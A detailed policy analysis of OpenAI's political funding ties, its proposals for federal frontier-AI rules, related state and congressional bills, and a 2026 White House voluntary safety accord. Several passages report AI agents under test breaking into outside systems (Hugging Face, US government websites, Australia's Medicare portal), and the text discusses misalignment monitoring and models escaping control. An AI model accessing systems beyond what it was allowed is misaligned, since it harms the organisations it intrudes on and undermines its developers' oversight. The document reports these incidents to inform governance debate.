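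In a complaint announced on 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big, LTF's two partisan affiliates, of using shell companies to conceal how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each affiliate had sent more than 90% of its spending to a single Delaware corporation, and that together they had paid the two corporations over $10 million so far that year. Both corporations were registered on the same date and gave mail centres as their addresses. The complaint concerns where the network's money went, so even if the Center is right, that would not help to establish whether any of the money came from OpenAI.

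The FEC has in any case been unable to enforce the law, because it needs four commissioners to do so (Garrett, 2025). By May 2026, it had been short of that number for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases, NOTUS reported. The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. On 1 December, a Senate committee advanced two of President Trump's nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

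### Chris Lehane's part in setting up the group

OpenAI's claim that it does not direct LTF barely addresses how the group began. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, a harsh critic of OpenAI, that Brockman and Lehane took part in conversations in 2025, before LTF's launch that August, with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. They discussed the need to shape "industry-friendly policies". According to Transformer, Lehane was then one of several people who advised on creating LTF, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI.

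An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that the people setting up the super PAC in 2025 had consulted Lehane, but that he had "no current involvement". Lehane told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its launch and wanted to let it be "their own independent outside thing". He has also criticised the group publicly, telling the Washington Post's policy news service that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

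It is unclear from these answers in what capacity Lehane gave the advice. Brockman's political donations are at least outside his ordinary work of running a technology company. But Lehane's job is to influence AI policy on OpenAI's behalf, so it is hard to see how he could help design a political group with the same purpose separately from that job. In May, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had provided neither funding nor "any other support" to LTF, which is true only if Lehane's advice does not count as support from OpenAI.

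Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Josh Vlasto as one of LTF's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, quoted in Obsolete, said the two men had worked together on the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, which makes the claim plausible. But Transformer cited no one with direct knowledge, and OpenAI and LTF may have had other reasons for not denying it.

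If Lehane did choose Vlasto, he had a large influence on what sort of group LTF became, because LTF maintains that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt make all its decisions. That would not show that Lehane or OpenAI directed the group afterwards. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote online that, as he understood it, Lehane could shut LTF down in its current form. He asked to be corrected if he was wrong. Obsolete treats it as significant that nobody corrected him, but silence on social media is very weak evidence that he was right.

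The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in LTF. It called LTF "the brainchild of Chris Lehane", OpenAI's political strategist. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin". She argued that nobody could believe a group conceived by Lehane and funded by OpenAI's president was not doing the company's bidding.

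Haworth's suspicion about the company's motives is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI lied. Lehane's advice in 2025 is compatible with every sentence of the June post, and the Project offered no documents showing that LTF was his idea. Haworth also said that OpenAI opposed the strongest AI safety laws, but by then the company had endorsed the Illinois safety bill. The better criticism is that the post was intended to explain OpenAI's relationship with LTF and should have mentioned that the company's head of global affairs had helped set the group up.

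### Nathan Leamer's messages

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's denials came from inside LTF's network. On 3 May 2026, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told Transformer by text message that "four separate entities" were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". In a later message about how much say "corporate funders" had, he added that LTF funded his group.

LTF and OpenAI both contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, LTF's spokesperson, said that neither LTF nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit "has ever received funding from OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or "been involved with" it.

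Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. LTF gave Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025, a few weeks after the Brockmans' gift. The couple had supplied about half of LTF's money by then. Leamer could easily have thought of LTF's main backers as his own funders and called them by the names of their associated companies. If so, OpenAI's denial is accurate, because the Brockmans gave to LTF and not to Build American AI. It is also a little misleading, because some of their money probably paid for Build American AI's work.

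OpenAI may instead have funded Build American AI, in which case two spokespeople made false statements on the record. This seems much less likely, since Leamer was writing informally and gave no amount or date for any payment by the company. But the public cannot rule it out, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. OpenAI could strengthen its denial by letting an independent accountant confirm that it has made no payments to the nonprofit, directly or through others.

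Leamer, a senior figure in LTF's network, may have been using shorthand, but his messages suggest that he thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's a month before OpenAI publicly said the donation was personal.

### Whom the statement convinced

Brockman himself had told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations were in service of OpenAI's mission, according to the reporter's paraphrase, which Obsolete quotes. He may well have used his own money and decided for himself, but by this account he gave partly to further the company's aims. OpenAI describes its mission as benefiting humanity, so Brockman may not have meant its profits. However, a donor who thought lighter rules would serve that mission would give to the same group as one who wanted to protect the company's value.

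Theodore Schleifer, the New York Times reporter who covered the donation, has argued that companies like such arrangements because "you can have it both ways". A company can disown an executive's gift when it is embarrassing and claim credit for it when that is useful. No published evidence shows OpenAI claiming credit for the gift to LTF, though it may not have needed to. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants, because the company's executives fund it. He was replying to an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who had called it a mistake to equate LTF with the company's global affairs team and said the two had "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

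Kasten was reporting his own experience, and nobody has surveyed congressional staff on the point. But at least one employee who welcomed the June post seems to have had a similar worry. Shantanu Jain was pleased that employees could now show the post to congressional offices, and he evidently thought some of those offices needed to see it.

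## OpenAI's proposals for mandatory federal rules

OpenAI has published two accounts of the federal law it wants. The first is a nine-page blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on 3 June, two days after OpenAI published a post distancing itself from Leading the Future. The second is Chris Lehane's post of 9 September, which urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Lehane's post is more urgent but less detailed, and refers readers to the blueprint for the law's design. Neither document names Greg Brockman as an author, though Lehane borrows his phrase "defenders window" to argue that time is short.

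Both documents concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, and a short list of extreme dangers. These include help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. OpenAI also wants governments to track "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Khan (2026) critiques the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows its title. She notes that the list of dangers leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, the harms that prompted most AI regulation so far. She finds the narrow focus defensible, because catastrophes would come from the listed dangers, but also convenient for companies that make frontier models.

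### What developers would have to do

The blueprint would require developers to test their models for severe risks, publish a safety framework, guard the files that contain a trained model, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Once the government had enough expert staff, it would test the most capable models before release.

Lehane repeats much of this in general terms and adds two duties that would apply while a company is developing a model. The company would have to monitor the model for misalignment, which he defines as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. If the model broke into another organisation's systems and accessed, altered or destroyed something important there, the company would also have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

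| Requirement | Source | Who must comply | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Blueprint; September post in outline | Frontier developers | The developer, then its auditor | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |
| Annual compliance audit | Blueprint | Large frontier developers | An auditor that the developer hires | The same |
| Periodic technical assessment | Blueprint; September post in outline | Developers above a capability threshold | Assessors certified by the government | The government receives the findings; no penalty specified |
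| Evaluation before release | Blueprint | Developers of the most capable models | The government | After a bad result, the developer publishes the findings and its response, and may still release the model |
| Incident reporting | Blueprint, for deployed models; September post, scope undecided | Frontier developers | No recipient named | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |
| Monitoring for misalignment | September post | Frontier developers | Nobody named | Not specified |
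| Written notice of a break-in | September post | The developer of the model | Nobody named; the notice goes to the affected organisation | Not specified |

An auditor would check whether a developer had complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. A technical assessor would examine the developer's technology, including models that the company uses only internally and any progress towards recursive self-improvement.

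Khan doubts that the audits would be independent enough, because the developer would choose and pay the auditor, write the framework that the auditor checks, and decide what to remove from its public reports. She argues that government staff could do the assessments instead, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine, and that they might do so sooner than OpenAI's proposed network of private assessors could.

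OpenAI wants companies to face consequences for breaking the rules, but it doesn't name a fine or an agency to impose one. The blueprint does say that liability law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. This is a real change, because OpenAI had previously backed the proposed liability shield in Illinois. But as Khan points out, the statement doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue it, or whether following the federal rules would count in its defence.

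Lehane was also slightly unclear about whether he wanted Congress to impose the two new duties immediately. He wrote that developers "should be required" to carry them out, but he put them under a heading about industry standards. He added that OpenAI was building its own reporting system, which he hoped would later inform federal rules.

### Whether the government could stop a release

The blueprint assigns model evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department that already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire experts quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. CAISI would also set standards for outside assessors and certify them.

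OpenAI was partly responding to an executive order that President Trump signed in early June, which set up voluntary government testing. OpenAI called the order an important step forward in its announcement of the blueprint, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Lehane told Politico that the company would still press Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI, which Lehane said had the "sophisticated testing" they required.

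OpenAI's blueprint states that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose Congress set the deadline at 30 days (the blueprint suggests no number). If CAISI reported on day 20 that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the developer could publish that finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model. If CAISI were still testing on day 31, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. Khan regards this as the weakest point in the plan, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe and the check would be least effective when CAISI was most overworked. She suggests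 giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

The policy analyst Dean Ball thought OpenAI's design "reasonable" because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified channels, is less likely to become a system in which companies need government permission to release anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who quotes Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, expects that the government would act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not the law gave it the power. He may be right, but relying on that would leave the decision to whoever was in the White House, with no rules about evidence or appeals.

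OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, proposed a different regime eight days after the blueprint. It was modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, Khan reports.

Lehane's September post gives no public body that power either. He writes that governments should agree on when AI development "should slow or stop", but doesn't say who would give the order. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* overstated the post by listing "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests. Lehane describes a gate that OpenAI had introduced for its own model Astra, before wider use inside the company, and does not ask Congress to require one.

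A bill then before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have gone further. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary again found such a risk. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

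The bill is weaker than the blueprint in another respect, because the summary does not mention CAISI or any government test before release. Private verifiers, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, would instead examine the largest developers continuously and report any imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

OpenAI supported only parts of this bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Lehane endorsed the bill's independent audits at a round table with lawmakers. CBS described this as the company's first support for a federal requirement of outside assessment. OpenAI had already called for such a requirement in its June blueprint, so only its support for one in an actual bill was new. CBS did not report that Lehane had endorsed the power to suspend models, and OpenAI did not ask for it in either of its own documents.

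### The state laws and the price of a federal one

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard until Congress adopts one. The blueprint builds on three state laws.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. When loss of control of a model causes injury or damage, the company generally has 15 days to tell state regulators, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

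New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credits New York with showing that a second state could adopt California's approach. Illinois went further by requiring independent verification of some company disclosures. That requirement gave OpenAI a model for the annual audit in its blueprint, since California's law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, relies mainly on what companies publish and report themselves.

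In the blueprint, OpenAI couples its call for national rules with a request that Congress pre-empt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is in place. The federal law would therefore largely replace the state laws that OpenAI praises as a foundation for it. States could still regulate other subjects, such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

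Khan's chief worry is that pre-emption could remove California's working law before the federal system is ready. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that are supposed to replace them, and there is no agreed way yet to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's wording partly guards against this by putting the federal framework first, but a framework can be "in place" on paper well before anyone can enforce it.

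Mowshowitz was willing to consider the exchange, and said that with good details it might be the minimum deal worth accepting. He wanted pre-emption limited to specific subjects, such as audits and transparency reports. If Congress barred states from legislating on frontier risk in general and then never returned to it, nobody could fill the gaps. He also thought fines of a million dollars were far too small, and feared that the federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all.

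The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the narrow version. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. The Act would leave in place laws of general application and laws protecting children, and would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. Fines for breaking those rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

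Lehane's September post doesn't mention pre-emption or CAISI. He may have left out pre-emption because the post also announced support for four state bills, and asking Congress to override state laws would have seemed inconsistent with that support. But he had not withdrawn the request. The post still recommends the blueprint and describes state laws as a baseline that Congress can "ultimately codify".

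### How OpenAI's position changed

A year earlier, OpenAI had taken the opposite position on some of these issues, lobbying against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it warned Newsom in a public letter about the cost of state rules for small companies. That December, Republican leaders in Congress dropped an attempt to put pre-emption into a defence bill, the second such defeat of the year. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) listed OpenAI among the companies that had argued for a federal standard overriding state AI rules.

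OpenAI has therefore been fairly steady in supporting pre-emption, but the company now accepts more regulation alongside it. Unlike the moratorium OpenAI supported in 2025, the 2026 blueprint includes audits, incident reports and government testing. For anyone who thinks frontier AI needs oversight, this is a much better offer, despite the gaps Khan found.

OpenAI shifted its position on state rules again over the summer. In July, Lehane still warned states against "mission creep", meaning taking on national security questions or highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against, by making companies monitor models during training and testing and adopt tighter security. In the September post, Lehane endorsed SB 813, which sets up a state process for approving organisations to assess AI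 risks. He said he still preferred such assessments to happen at the federal level, but that California could lead until Congress acted.

The other three California bills in that post are narrower. AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors, and AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. SB 1119 covers children's use of companion chatbots, with age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Going by Lehane's descriptions, only SB 1119 would put substantial new duties directly on a company like OpenAI. The others regulate auditors, assessors or DNA suppliers, so endorsing them was a smaller concession than the number of bills suggests.

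Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". He wrote that AI agents could now do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, and were speeding up the research behind the next models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". In Lehane's view, voluntary promises were no longer enough, and businesses and governments would not adopt technology they didn't trust.

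The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was still testing helps explain what the company added to its proposals after the June blueprint. The incident came to light in July. The blueprint's incident reports cover only "deployed models", so OpenAI would probably not have had to report a break-in by models it was still testing to anyone. The written notice that Lehane proposed in September covers "development or evaluation", and would have required the company to tell Hugging Face.

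That is the most important change between the two documents. It makes the proposal stricter, though still modest. A victim would learn of a break-in, but Lehane did not specify which other incidents a company would have to report to the government.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics have long suspected that big companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wanted from California could become a "moat" around established developers if the rules spread to more companies. Newer firms would need extra staff, technology and review committees, which would slow development. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules in its letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

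The Next Web made a related complaint about the September post, arguing that well-funded frontier developers already did everything on OpenAI's list. A federal law would therefore require little of OpenAI and a lot of a company trying to catch up.

Lehane had already addressed this, writing that the rules should bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety law to restrict open models, whose files anyone can download. He argued that public rules would reduce the power of the big developers, because those developers now mostly decide for themselves how to manage the risks.

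The strength of this reply depends on where Congress sets the threshold, and OpenAI has not proposed one. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it became a serious competitor. The FRONTIER Act, which does specify thresholds, would require annual audits only from companies with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would require continuous outside verification only from those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending. Smaller companies would have duties only if they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those duties would be lighter, mainly publishing a report on each new model and disclosing serious incidents.

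The moat objection is much weaker with thresholds like these, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit. It is stronger against a law with low or vague thresholds, which the blueprint's wording would also permit.

OpenAI could still gain from strict rules. It has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it intends to keep them, a law requiring the same of Anthropic, Google and Meta would remove a competitive disadvantage. That gives OpenAI a commercial motive to support such a law, but the public would also benefit if the safeguards work. Kimura himself acknowledged that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

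### What Congress did

In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from Obernolte's office. In his July post, Lehane called their work "a productive step forward". On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

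Pre-emption, which would let federal rules override state ones, was the hardest part of OpenAI's proposed exchange to win support for. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

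On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would leave the industry to police itself. If both articles describe the same talks, OpenAI was encouraging negotiations over the power to block models, which it had opposed giving to CAISI. Its support for the talks did not, however, commit it to everything in the draft.

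Around the time it backed the FRONTIER Act's audits, OpenAI also endorsed three bills whose titles concern biological data, according to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). Congress had little time left by then, and by 16 September the window for passing anything before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Brockman signed the White House accord, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

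The FRONTIER Act has not advanced either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in December, members of Congress were already discussing what to do about AI in the new Congress, which convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

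## The White House accord that Brockman signed

Congress had passed none of these bills by 29 September 2026, when President Trump hosted a White House lunch for technology executives and investors. Brockman attended for OpenAI. Afterwards Trump went out to the driveway with House Speaker Mike Johnson and a group of guests, and took questions for about 30 minutes while the executives stood behind him, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Late that day he posted a safety agreement on Truth Social, his social media site, with his signature and six others.

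Besides Brockman, the signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). xAI is now part of SpaceX, so some later articles list SpaceX instead. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a highly critical account of the accord, Görgen (2026) counted some 20 guests at the lunch, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which is not among the six companies that signed.

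OpenAI was the only one of the six whose chief executive did not sign. Sam Altman was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That is probably why OpenAI sent its president.

A few hours earlier, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and Rugaber and colleagues reported that he refused to support calls for "guardrails". He also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is the only reason the phrase appears in the accord's name. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explain that the phrase refers broadly to AI, not to machines that outperform humans at everything.

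### The four layers

Trump called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), an article from the Indian news agency ANI, gives almost all of its contents.

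The signatories accept that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They set out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The first layer is the company's own controls. The company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they are aligned with its intentions, during both training and deployment. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this clause with the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer.

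The other three layers check the first. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

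The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. News reports differ on how firmly the companies committed to the four layers. webindia123 wrote that the document "mandates" them, while Mascellino wrote that companies "should" adopt them. Mascellino's wording is closer to the accord's legal effect, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI had gone further in its June blueprint, proposing that annual audits be required by law.

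### What the text leaves open

The accord's design resembles the way a large company checks its accounts, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the licence financial auditors need, the published standards they work to, or the signed opinion that investors can read.

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor. A specialist research group, an accounting firm or a small consultancy could all qualify as an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and the accord sets no test of independence. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint have the same weakness, but under the blueprint a government body would certify the people who do the technical assessments.

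The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company decided to check a model for dangerous biological knowledge once, at the end of training, an auditor could confirm that the company had done the check properly, but the accord does not require the auditor to assess whether one check was enough. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight".

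The signatories also don't promise to publish anything. The reports go to the board committee, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. This fits poorly with the accord's stated purpose of giving confidence to customers and the public as well as the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. They would learn little from an audit that only a company's directors could read.

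### When an auditor finds a failure

Suppose a company has an alarm meant to alert its staff whenever a model under test reaches the open internet. An external auditor tries the alarm 20 times, and it fails three times.

The auditor reports this to the board committee, which should ensure that the company repairs the alarm. The internal team has the same responsibility. The signatories also agreed that companies need robust processes for resolving problems promptly, so a board that ignored the report would break the company's commitment.

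The accord sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the auditor to test the alarm again. In the meantime, the company may continue training the model or release it. It does not have to tell the government, its customers or anyone whose computers the model might have entered. If the directors decide that three failures in 20 are tolerable, the auditor has no one else to report to under the accord.

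Other rules might apply from that point. California's SB 53 would require the company to report to the state if it lost control of the model and someone died or was injured as a result. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would require a licensed verifier to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent danger.

Two OpenAI incidents show what the accord might and might not change. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. According to Görgen, OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Their discovery by outsiders is a good argument for the third layer. The other incident was a break-in at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of it in August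 but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. The accord would not have required OpenAI to notify the government at all.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is a fair description if it means that the companies have given their word in public and would be embarrassed to break it, but the phrase has no legal meaning. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the document contains no consequences for a company that ignores it.

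Görgen reports that Speaker Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be, and that Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. Those agencies enforce laws, and breaking the accord is not illegal. A company might get into legal trouble for falsely telling investors or customers that it was complying, but it could avoid this by saying nothing about its compliance.

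The accord refers to legislation only once, near the end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Codifying the steps would make them legally enforceable. The signatories added that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

The wording is weak. "Over time" sets no date, and "may" leaves open the possibility that a law would not be sensible. The sentence also omits who would enforce the law and whether it would displace state rules, the question on which Congress had been stuck all year. The wording was loose enough for people with very different positions to sign. Trump signed on the day he rejected guardrails, and Amodei signed while calling for slower development. Brockman's signature therefore shows that he was willing to have OpenAI acknowledge that a law might one day be sensible. Three weeks earlier, the company had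 gone much further by asking Congress for mandatory rules before lawmakers went home.

### Defenders and sceptics

The accord's supporters like it for different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read this as a claim that the job was done. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, which includes finding ways to make models safer.

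The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offered a more qualified defence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The sceptics mostly object to the lack of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead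 of the company's leaders. His change to the text would be small, but it would address the largest gap in the faulty alarm example, because someone outside the company would know the alarm had failed.

Sacks answers the point about enforcement by saying that the law already punishes companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reported. This reply is strong for the harms that the accord covers, because a lawsuit after a biological attack would be of little use to the victims.

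The United States tried a similar approach in July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI. Some of those commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. The 2026 accord is a little more definite because it names a body inside each company that must read the auditor's report, but it does not settle who is qualified to write that report.

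How much this matters depends on whether the accord comes before a law or replaces one. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but the administration seems to prefer it as a replacement. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation. If so, the accord could make a binding law less likely by giving reluctant members of Congress a reason to wait and see whether it works.

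### An overseer and the first deadlines

At the White House, Trump said that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The proposed committee may have become this force, though the force's known members are government officials rather than independent experts.

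The force met the six companies on Thursday 3 December, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, which correspond to the four layers as follows.

| Layer of the accord | What each company has now agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
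| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will now be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which the September text did not allow. But Stan notes that the companies have no date by which an audit must be finished, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they face no penalty for missing the deadlines. The promise about the board is only to "aim" for a meeting.

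Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before its deadline for having minimum standards in place, so an auditor who started work at once might have few standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, they could differ across the six companies.

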